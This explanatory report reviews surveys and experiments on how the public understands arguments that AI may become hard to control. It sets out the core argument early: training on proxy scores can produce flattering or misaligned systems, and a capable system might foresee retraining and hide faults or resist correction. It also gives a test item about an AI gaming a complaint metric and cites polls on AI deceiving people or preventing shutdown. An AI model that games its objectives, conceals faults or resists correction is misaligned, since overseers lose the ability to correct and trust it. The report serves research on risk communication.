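# Which explanations of why AI may be hard to control change what the public understands

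## What is being explained, and how can a study tell whether it was understood?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers think it could lead to human extinction or to a permanent and severe loss of human power, a possibility usually called existential risk from AI. These researchers and some campaign groups have tried to explain the danger to the public. Some of their explanations compare people with animals or describe how companies train AI. Others cite eminent scientists, recount incidents or simply warn of extinction. Survey researchers have tested some of these explanations on ordinary readers. Most recorded how worried the readers were afterwards or which laws they would support, but few checked whether the readers could say why control might fail.

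### The claim

The argument has three steps, and a person can accept one and get stuck at the next.

The explanation starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour. In a payroll program, every result follows from a rule that a programmer wrote. To make a chatbot, developers set up a network with an enormous number of adjustable values, feed it examples, score its output, and let an automatic procedure adjust the values to raise the score. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast in safety engineering, where older methods of hazard analysis suit machines whose objectives are explicitly programmed and stable, while the objectives of AI models may be neither.

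The score used in training only stands in for what the developers want. If people rate a chatbot's answers and prefer the ones that praise them, training can produce a chatbot that flatters users when the developers wanted one that gives honest advice. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

A wrong aim in a weak system is a nuisance, because somebody notices it and retrains the system. The last step of the argument is that a system more capable than its supervisors might foresee the retraining. Because retraining would interfere with its aim, the system would have a reason to hide the problem or resist the correction.

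Some sources use "loss of control" to cover more than the argument about training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which (as Barrett and colleagues summarise it) people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which people could lose to AI far below superhuman level. So a reader who says "we'll depend on it so much that nobody dares turn it off" has understood a real concern about loss of control, though not the argument about training.

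Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. Some find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others think it a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. When O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers in 2024 to name their one greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. (These figures clash less than they seem to. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.)

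A sceptical professor may follow every step of the argument and still think it fails, so a study cannot use agreement with the conclusion to measure understanding.

### Five outcomes that studies run together

Understanding here means being able to say why control might fail and to apply that reason to a new case. Risk perception is how likely or serious a person judges the danger to be. Policy support is backing for a particular measure, and intention to act is what a person says they will do about the issue. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks are important.

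Denise, a hypothetical school secretary, reads an article in which famous scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity. She answers the same questions before and after reading it.

| Outcome | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Why might a company be unable to correct its own AI? | "No idea" | "It could turn evil" |
| Risk perception | How likely is it that people lose control of AI, from 0 to 100? | 20 | 45 |
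| Policy support | Should the government license the most powerful AI systems? | Unsure | Yes |
| Salience | Which three problems matter most to the country? | Prices, health care, crime | Prices, health care, crime |
| Intention to act | Would you write to your representative about AI? | No | No |

The article would look like a success in a study that asked only the second question or only the third, even though Denise has no better idea than before of why control might fail and AI is still nowhere on her list. Suppose her brother-in-law, a plumber, then gets a careful account of how training works. Afterwards he can explain a failure he has never come across, but he lowers his estimate from 30 to 20 because he now thinks the company would catch such faults in testing. A survey of concern would record a failure, even though he understands more than he did before.

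Real polls show this kind of gap too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polling in which around 60% of people say loss-of-control scenarios concern them, while AI ranks low on the public's list of important problems.

### What each kind of study can prove

A survey experiment is the strongest of the common designs. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can therefore attribute differences in the answers to the texts, apart from random noise.

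Some invented numbers show why the comparison group matters. One group reads a message about AI, and its average concern, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 50. Another group reads an article about gardening, and its concern about AI rises from 40 to 46. Gardening did not do that. Perhaps the questions themselves set people thinking, or a worrying story broke on the day of the survey. Whatever it was, it presumably affected the people who read the message as well, so it has to come off their total:

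(50 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 4

The message accounts for 4 points and not 10.

The main weakness of a before-and-after study without a comparison group is that it reports the whole change in people's answers, including any part the explanation didn't cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has this weakness. It polled the audience of a talk at Harvard and matched the before and after answers of 89 people, whose average estimate of existential risk rose by about 6 percentage points. The event probably caused some of that rise, since newcomers to the topic changed their estimates most, but there is no way to tell how much.

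Changes in people's answers are even harder to interpret when the questions differ between the two rounds. In the experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. This matters little when they compare randomly assigned groups, because the difference in questions affects every group alike. But they also gave one group alarming articles and compared that group only with itself. Its confidence in safety testing fell, and part of that fall could be because the later questions invited gloomier answers.

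Asking people the same questions before and after is usually a good idea in a randomised experiment, because accounting for each person's starting point removes much of the noise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six political experiments on 13,163 Americans and found that asking beforehand made the measured effects slightly smaller. The gain in precision usually outweighs that. They cite an earlier estimate that detecting a fairly small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) takes about 1,000 people with one round of questions and 200 to 600 with two.

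MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, measures only how compelling people find messages relative to one another. People repeatedly see a few messages and pick the most and least compelling, which produces a ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues used it to rank 18 messages about AI. The method makes people choose between messages that they could rate equally on an ordinary scale. But the ranking is relative, so one message would come top even if people found none of the 18 compelling. A person who picks a message as compelling may also have believed it already, or may believe it no more than before.

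In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a speech and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Their average rating appears as a line under the speech. The research firm Engagious has run such tests on messages about AI. They are good for finding the sentence where an audience loses interest. But the groups are small and usually have no comparison group, and the average can rise at a phrase that half the group misunderstands.

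Finally, researchers can let people answer in their own words and then sort the answers into categories, which is called coding. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. The researchers drew up categories from a pilot study, had a language model assign each answer to a category and check the assignment, and then reviewed the results by hand. They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI. About 17% picked AI in an earlier YouGov poll that listed it as an option. The open question better reflects what is on people's minds, though the lower figure may partly reflect people leaving AI out because they thought it would look silly.

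The question and the categories determine what coding measures. In the Rethink Priorities survey, a single word such as "robots" was enough for an answer to count in the AI category, so the 9% shows how often AI came to mind, but not people's reasons. The same method could have measured understanding if the survey had asked "why?" and sorted the answers by reason.

### What distorts the answers

People may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. In online survey experiments, this seems to be a smaller problem than critics feared. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for it in studies with more than 12,000 participants and argue that such experiments are robust to it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and conclude that its impact is probably limited.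 This evidence is less reassuring about a lecture hall. At Harvard, Soares gave the talk, Kestin moderated, and the audience filled in the second survey at the same event. As Kestin and Soares note, the poll's anonymity helps somewhat, but it does not rule out social pressure.

The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before anyone spoke, 93% of the matched respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who saw the same sentence in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room were in the matched sample. Results from this audience may not apply to people with no interest in the book.

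The answer format also affects the numbers people give. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people who clicked on buttons showing ranges gave much lower chances of disaster, before reading anything, than people who typed a figure or moved a slider. Ranges can also exaggerate a change. At Harvard, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. But 61% of the respondents did not change their answer, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median was near the edge of a range, so it took few people to move it into the next one.

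The worst way to measure a change in attitude is to ask people how much they have changed. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) told people that a Republican state legislator in Minnesota faced an allegation of sexual harassment, and asked whether this made them less likely to vote for him. Of the Democrats, 87% said yes, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In a parallel experiment, a randomly chosen half of the participants learned of the allegation, and everyone then rated their support for him on a seven-point scale. The allegation had almost no effect among Democrats (0.02 points) but lowered support among Republicans by 2 points. The self-reports showed the opposite pattern largely because people used the question to say what they thought of the legislator, and Democrats would not have voted for him anyway. (A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock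 (2021)*, corrects two numbers and some wording but does not change the conclusions.) A survey that asks "did this message make you more worried about AI?" risks the same error, because people who were already worried will say yes.

### What a test of understanding would ask

Physics teachers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when students could pass a course and still hold the everyday ideas about motion that it was supposed to replace. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test with no mathematics in it. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) recounts how teachers gave it at the start and end of a course to see what the teaching had achieved. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes how the makers of such tests, called concept inventories, design each wrong answer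 to match a particular misconception, so that a mistake shows what the student believes instead.

An item on loss of control might go like this. A water company trains an AI system to keep the number of customer complaints low. Complaints fall by half. An engineer then finds that the system has been sending angry callers to an online form that does not work. What is the best explanation?

- A programmer wrote a rule telling the system to use that form. (Misconception: people write out an AI system's behaviour by hand.)
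- The system came to dislike the customers. (Misconception: AI is dangerous only if it develops human malice.)
- The system has broken down and needs a restart. (Misconception: harmful behaviour is always a malfunction.)
- Training rewarded fewer complaints, and a broken form produces fewer complaints. (Correct.)

A follow-up question would ask about the hardest step in the argument. If the system plans far better than its engineers do, and they intend to retrain it next week, why might its skill at planning make the fault harder to correct? A reader who has followed the argument can answer that the system may foresee the retraining and act to avoid it. The water company setting matters as much as the answer options, because if the explanation and the test both used flattering chatbots, a reader could score full marks from memory. Like any other measure, the test would also need a comparison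 group, and readers would ideally take it again some weeks later.

A test of understanding should leave out whether the danger is real, because experts disagree widely about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts see as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that people think it comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society. A test can fairly score whether a person can follow the argument, but it has to record separately whether they believe it.

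Building a concept inventory takes a great deal of labour, according to *Little Tricky Logic*, and its makers have to test it on many people before they can trust it. Researchers should also expect modest gains in understanding. Even after ordinary physics teaching, few students fully grasp the concept of force, as *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) notes, and readers spend only a few minutes on most messages about AI.

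No known study of AI-risk messages has used such a test to compare explanations. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) lists a concept inventory for artificial intelligence, but as a computer science course subject, alongside programming and operating systems. AI Impacts asked its participants "Do you understand this argument?", which measures only whether people think they do. Hou and colleagues gave a reading quiz after each article but used the scores only to exclude participants. They dropped anyone with fewer than 7 of 9 answers right, which reduced the sample from 900 to 815.

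The nearest thing is a school survey, *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which did not test a message. Researchers asked pupils to describe in their own words what AI is and how it works, then sorted the answers by misconception. One misconception was that AI is a machine with its knowledge installed in advance. About one pupil in six could answer neither question. One pupil who wrote "I don't know" still said that AI is in machines, and gave phones and computers as examples.

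## What do people believe about controlling AI before anyone explains it?

Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI might endanger humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September on the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month.

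So people need less persuading to worry about loss of control than campaigners might suppose, but they need more help understanding it. None of these questions covers why an AI system might escape control, and the few surveys that come near the subject show large gaps in what people know.

### What the worry is about

The size of the worried majority depends a good deal on the question. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race, and only 41% were concerned. Somebody who gives AI a 2% chance of killing everyone can truthfully be "somewhat concerned" that it could potentially threaten survival, but might hesitate over "will cause". The YouGov question also left people to think of AI for themselves. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion, because warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news shortly before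 the Quinnipiac poll. Gallup (2026) did find attitudes souring over the year: the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. (It had been 40% in 2023, so this was a return to an earlier level.)

People can also fear for human survival without thinking of loss of control. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone worried about a dictator with an AI-designed virus belongs among the 73%, yet may believe that the AI would do exactly what the dictator told it to do.

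Poll questions that mention control are more relevant here. In a Yahoo and YouGov survey in October 2025, 63% of Americans thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control, so that belief was common well before the news of September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. This question measures support for a policy, and it is easy to agree with because hardly anybody would argue for the opposite. It also leaves "human control" undefined, so one person may be thinking of a superintelligence and another of a hiring program that rejects applicants with nobody checking.

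An answer about extinction may partly express a general unease about AI, which is another reason not to read too much into any single answer. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a study from October 2025 in which 403 people in the United States rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from fake videos to superintelligence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest (the average correlation between any two was 0.48), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian surveillance, followed by the loss of jobs.

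Party affiliation has probably started to matter more, too. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found almost no difference between the parties, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thinking AI very or extremely risky for society. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two questions differ, so the gap may not have grown by quite that much. But participants in message experiments from 2023 or 2025 probably had less of a party line to follow than people do now, so those results may not apply as well to today's public.

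### What people know about AI as it is

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is one of the few surveys to test knowledge as well as worry. In autumn 2025, the firm asked 2,000 American adults when AI would be able to do various things, including some it can already do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Most respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate. Just under half knew that it can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

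A person could know both of these facts about AI without being able to explain either. But an argument about why an AI system might resist shutdown will probably seem rather abstract to someone who doesn't know that one ever has.

In the same survey, people who knew more were more worried. The researchers grouped people by how many of 16 questions they answered correctly. Among high scorers, 77% thought the risk of superhuman AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 52% of low scorers. This doesn't show that teaching people about AI will worry them, because the comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of education or interest in the news. Low scorers were also less likely to call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (68%, compared with 91% of high scorers), so some of them may have had weak opinions about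 everything in the survey.

Asking people how much they know about AI is a poor substitute for testing them. Those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge held views closer to the low scorers' than to the high scorers'. Unrestricted development of advanced AI had the support of 46% of them and 39% of the low scorers. Both groups were among the most likely to support it. Travis M. found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern. This is another reason to distrust questions like the one AI Impacts used, which asked people whether they understood an argument. Using AI often doesn't seem to make people much less worried either. In August 2026, half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who use it every day, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

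### Why some people reject the warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans that year whether they agreed with the statement and, in an open question, why or why not. It then sorted the answers of the 31.2% who disagreed into categories.

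The percentages people usually quote from this work are shares of that minority. The last column below gives rough shares of everyone surveyed, calculated by multiplying those percentages by 0.312. One answer could contain several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Rough share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
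| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | under 1% |

The wording of the statement probably explains much of the result in the first row. It invites a comparison with nuclear war, and many people objected to that ("It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote). Someone could object and still want strict rules for AI. Nuclear war is also a high standard for comparison. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

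Several of these reasons are not misunderstandings. A person can understand the whole argument about training and still think that climate change should be funded first, or that the benefits of AI are worth the risk, so a better explanation of how control might fail would give them no reason to change their answer. "AI will not cause extinction" is harder to classify, because many people asserted it without saying why.

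Only about 3% of the whole sample rejected the statement because they thought AI would be under human control. Most of this group meant that a machine necessarily obeys people, but a few meant that governments could and would regulate it.

Many more people accept the idea when researchers ask about it directly. Eom and colleagues found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed, and a quarter took neither side. Those who agreed did so even though the survey's introduction had told everyone that AI lets machines "learn" and change, and that some AI technologies can do what they need to do without human supervision.

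The 3% and 41.5% figures come from different questions asked two years apart. Open questions also tend to give lower figures, as in the British survey on causes of extinction, and people can leave out a belief because it seems too obvious to mention.

The statement is also ambiguous. A person who agrees with it may believe that programmers write out the system's behaviour, or may only have noticed that a chatbot does nothing until a user prompts it.

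If 73% of the public fear for human survival and 41.5% think that AI only follows instructions, at least 14% must hold both views, assuming neither figure changed much between the surveys. The two views are consistent for someone who mainly fears human misuse. This overlap suggests that correcting the belief that AI only follows instructions could improve people's understanding a good deal while barely changing how many of them are worried.

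### Five intuitions about control

The written answers that Rethink Priorities collected contain five beliefs that make the argument about loss of control harder to accept. Each has some sensible reasoning behind it.

- AI does only what its makers program it to do. This is how people have learned to think about computers, and it is right about a payroll program. One person argued that companies plainly control what their AI does, because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content.
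- People can switch it off. Every machine in a person's home has a plug or a battery, and the person using it decides when it stops. The respondent who raised this pictured one computer running the dangerous AI, and admitted to not fully understanding the subject.
- AI has no feelings, so it has no motive. People who seize power do so out of ambition, fear or resentment, and a machine without emotions seems to have no reason to bother. But a chess program takes its opponent's queen without resenting anybody, because training or programming has made it choose moves that win.
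- AI has no body. Killing people seems to require hands, or at least weapons, and a chatbot only produces text. The objection overlooks what text can do when it goes to a bank, a laboratory or a person willing to follow instructions. Only two respondents made it.
- AI is not dangerous yet. People judged the danger by the products they knew, and one complained that Siri couldn't take down a text message properly. Another had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

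As Rethink Priorities points out, the last belief is a reason to do nothing now only if a person also thinks that AI will not become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to respond when it does. Few respondents mentioned either. This belief is also the most likely to have changed since 2023, because it was based on what AI could do then. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 75% of adults expected somebody to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, and 67% expected superhuman AI.

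Not everyone believes that AI lacks feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that one in five American adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. These people are unlikely to object that AI has no motive, but they may wrongly suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it starts to hate us. An explanation that begins with training could help both groups because it doesn't require any claim about feelings.

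### The pictures people start from

In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said that in *The Terminator* "the robots came back and killed everybody", and that "people relate to that". He himself worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job.

The film gives people a vivid idea of the outcome but misleads them about the cause. Its robots have bodies and pursue people as enemies. That picture can frighten some viewers, but others can dismiss the whole danger by pointing out that real AI has neither a body nor any malice. Two of the five intuitions amount to this argument. Some of the people who disagreed with the 2023 statement blamed films for other people's fears.

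One interview and a handful of comments cannot show how much films influence the public. Research on the press is more systematic. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies, with mixed findings. One covered three decades of *The New York Times* and found more positive coverage of AI than negative. Another examined newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that coverage often presented AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. These studies describe what newspapers printed, which may differ from what readers took away.

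Interviews get closer to people's own ideas. Brauner and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups stressed that AI systems reflect the values and biases of their creators. This is often true, and it is useful to know about a system that screens job applicants. But it could mislead people about loss of control if they conclude that well-meaning developers will automatically produce a well-behaved AI.

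Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, including one in which AI considers humans a threat. Across the 71 scenarios overall, the public saw the developments as less likely than the experts did, but also as riskier and less beneficial. These results concern risk perception, and they fit a public that is uneasy about AI but doesn't expect many of these developments to happen.

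### Likely extinction, low priority

Some people say AI is likely to drive humanity extinct but don't count it among their top political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*, from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not name AI.

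In this poll, voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, so only about 2% did both. About 7 in every 100 voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 in every 100 other voters, and rounding could account for the difference.

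Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls were a poor guide to how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

Other surveys also found that people see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of Americans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, while 24.1% thought it was that risky for themselves. In the study by Travis M., 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Extinction would include the respondents, so people who answer differently for society and for themselves have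 probably not thought of it as something that will happen to them.

Helplessness may also be part of it. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said of AI. A voter who feels that way has little reason to use one of two choices on AI when the list includes rent and health care, which politicians at least promise to address.

It is also possible that many of the 27% do not believe what they told the pollster, or do not believe it in the way they believe their rent is going up. People can answer "likely" quickly and without committing to anything, whereas the question about top issues is harder to answer because naming AI means leaving out something else. Asking people how and when they think extinction would happen would help to distinguish considered forecasts from passing dread.

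## How far does one argument move people, and which arguments move them most?

Most people who read one short argument about the danger of AI don't change their estimate of the risk. In 2024 AI Impacts, a small research organisation, polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants said how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short text, and then answered again. In the main round 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate was about 24%, and reading an argument raised it by about 1.3 percentage points.

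Risk perception rose by 6 or 7 points in tests of news articles, videos and a public lecture. But most of the larger rises come from studies with no comparison group, so the difference in size may be partly due to how the researchers tested the messages.

### Ten arguments and a sham

AI Impacts recruited its participants online through Positly and gave each of them one of eleven texts. Ten were real arguments, each a few lines long, that also appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh was a sham: the same introduction as the others presented it as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

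Going by how much people's estimates rose, the eleven came out in roughly this order:

- Human activity getting out of hand. AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that everyone else finds catastrophic. It may speed up the development of other dangerous technologies. Or events may start to move too fast for people to steer them.
- New agents taking over. AI may become a second, more capable species. It may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Or people may hand over their decisions to AI because it makes them better, and so lose control of the future.
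- More abstract arguments, along with the sham. Nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems, AI will intensify competition, and anything with very large effects brings large risks.
- Expert opinion, in last place.

Two of the top three arguments are about what people might do with AI rather than loss of control. Human misuse was also the more common worry in the Quinnipiac poll. The argument closest to an account of training came near the bottom. In that argument, developers make an AI system by repeatedly modifying a random one towards the behaviour they want, so they don't know how the finished system works.

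The test was too small to rank eleven texts, so some of the other differences between them may be due to chance. If they are real, one reason may be that readers doubt that intelligence alone put humans above other species. Another may be that the expert argument cited estimates of around 5%, which was lower than many readers' own.

### What 45 people per argument can show

Dividing 500 people among eleven texts leaves about 45 readers for each. Suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter, of 15 points. (This is an assumption.) The standard error, which is how far a group's average typically strays through the luck of who happens to be in it, is then

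15 / √45 ≈ 2.2 points

The average effect was 1.3 points, but even if all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, chance alone would typically put about 7 points between the top and bottom of the ranking. A researcher would need a gap of more than 6 points between two arguments to be reasonably confident that one beat the other.

The assumed standard deviation of 15 may be too high. Since 65% of people didn't move, it implies that those who did typically moved by about 25 points. But a standard deviation of 10 would still give a standard error as large as 1.5, and the conclusion would be the same. The ranking is a decent source of hypotheses but very weak evidence about which argument works best. With a standard deviation of 15, detecting a 2-point difference between two arguments would take nearly 900 readers for each, or almost 10,000 for all eleven texts.

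Even the overall rise is uncertain. Among the roughly 455 people who read a real argument, the average rise was 1.3 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so it was slightly less than two standard errors above zero. Comparing the number of people who went up with the number who went down gives a similar result. If 100 people went up and 75 went down, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% or 7% of the time when rises and falls were equally likely.

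The sham argument makes these results harder to interpret. It came third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Only about 45 readers saw it, so its rank is as unreliable as any other. Still, its result suggests that some of the change after a real argument may have nothing to do with the argument. People can forget their first answer, particularly if they gave it on a slider, and slider users' estimates did change more in both directions. Being asked about the end of humanity twice in ten minutes may also change people's answers. An argument's effect should be measured by subtracting the rise after the sham from the rise after the argument, but the 1.3-point figure has not been adjusted in this way.

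The ratings are also hard to trust. Every text, including the sham, averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling people found it. Some readers of the sham may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case a researcher can't assume that a "compelling" rating has anything to do with catastrophe. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

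### What happens when people see the other side

In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 80 times, so this result is better evidence than the ranking. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

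People who saw counterarguments took part in a different round from people who didn't, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised test within one round. But the difference is in the expected direction, and the counterarguments had some force. For example, one counterargument to the argument that people will lose control by handing decisions to AI was that people already own software far better than they are at many things and don't seem to lose power because of it.

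Estimates may have fallen because readers judged the objections stronger than the arguments, or because the objections came last and nobody answered them. Or perhaps any list of objections makes a case look doubtful, whatever is on the list. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would help to separate these explanations. If estimates still fell, the missing replies would not be the reason.

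Live events offer a rough idea of what happens when both sides can answer. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Before it began, 92% of the audience said they could change their minds. Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x risk* noted that the vote hardly moved, and that the small change favoured the sceptics. (The voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, so the change may be an accident of who bothered.)

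People who see both sides may understand more and worry less, so a fall in their estimates doesn't mean that counterarguments harm understanding. AI Impacts didn't test whether its participants could explain either side, so its results can't show whether they understood more or less.

### An hour at Harvard, and who changed their minds

The audience at the Harvard event heard about an hour of discussion, much more than a few lines of argument. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that chatbots may be better able to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing. The average estimate of existential risk still rose by about 6 points, and 29 of the 35 people who changed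 their answer raised it.

Kestin and Soares also broke the results down by how much people said they had heard or read about the subject before that day.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

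The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. A drop of one answer range by each would be enough to produce the −4. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but they rightly call the result tentative.

The larger change among newcomers is more convincing. All the groups had similar estimates before the event, so newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. People who know the arguments well have presumably already taken them into account, so hearing them again for an hour gives them little reason to change. But respondents reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising things might decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

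Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really were updating their beliefs. They may be right, but people can also leave a good talk feeling confident yet unable to reconstruct the argument, and the survey had no question that could distinguish the two.

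The study had no comparison group, the audience chose to attend, and the speaker co-wrote the paper evaluating his own event. The 6-point rise is therefore a poor guide to how the same talk would affect people who had to be paid to listen.

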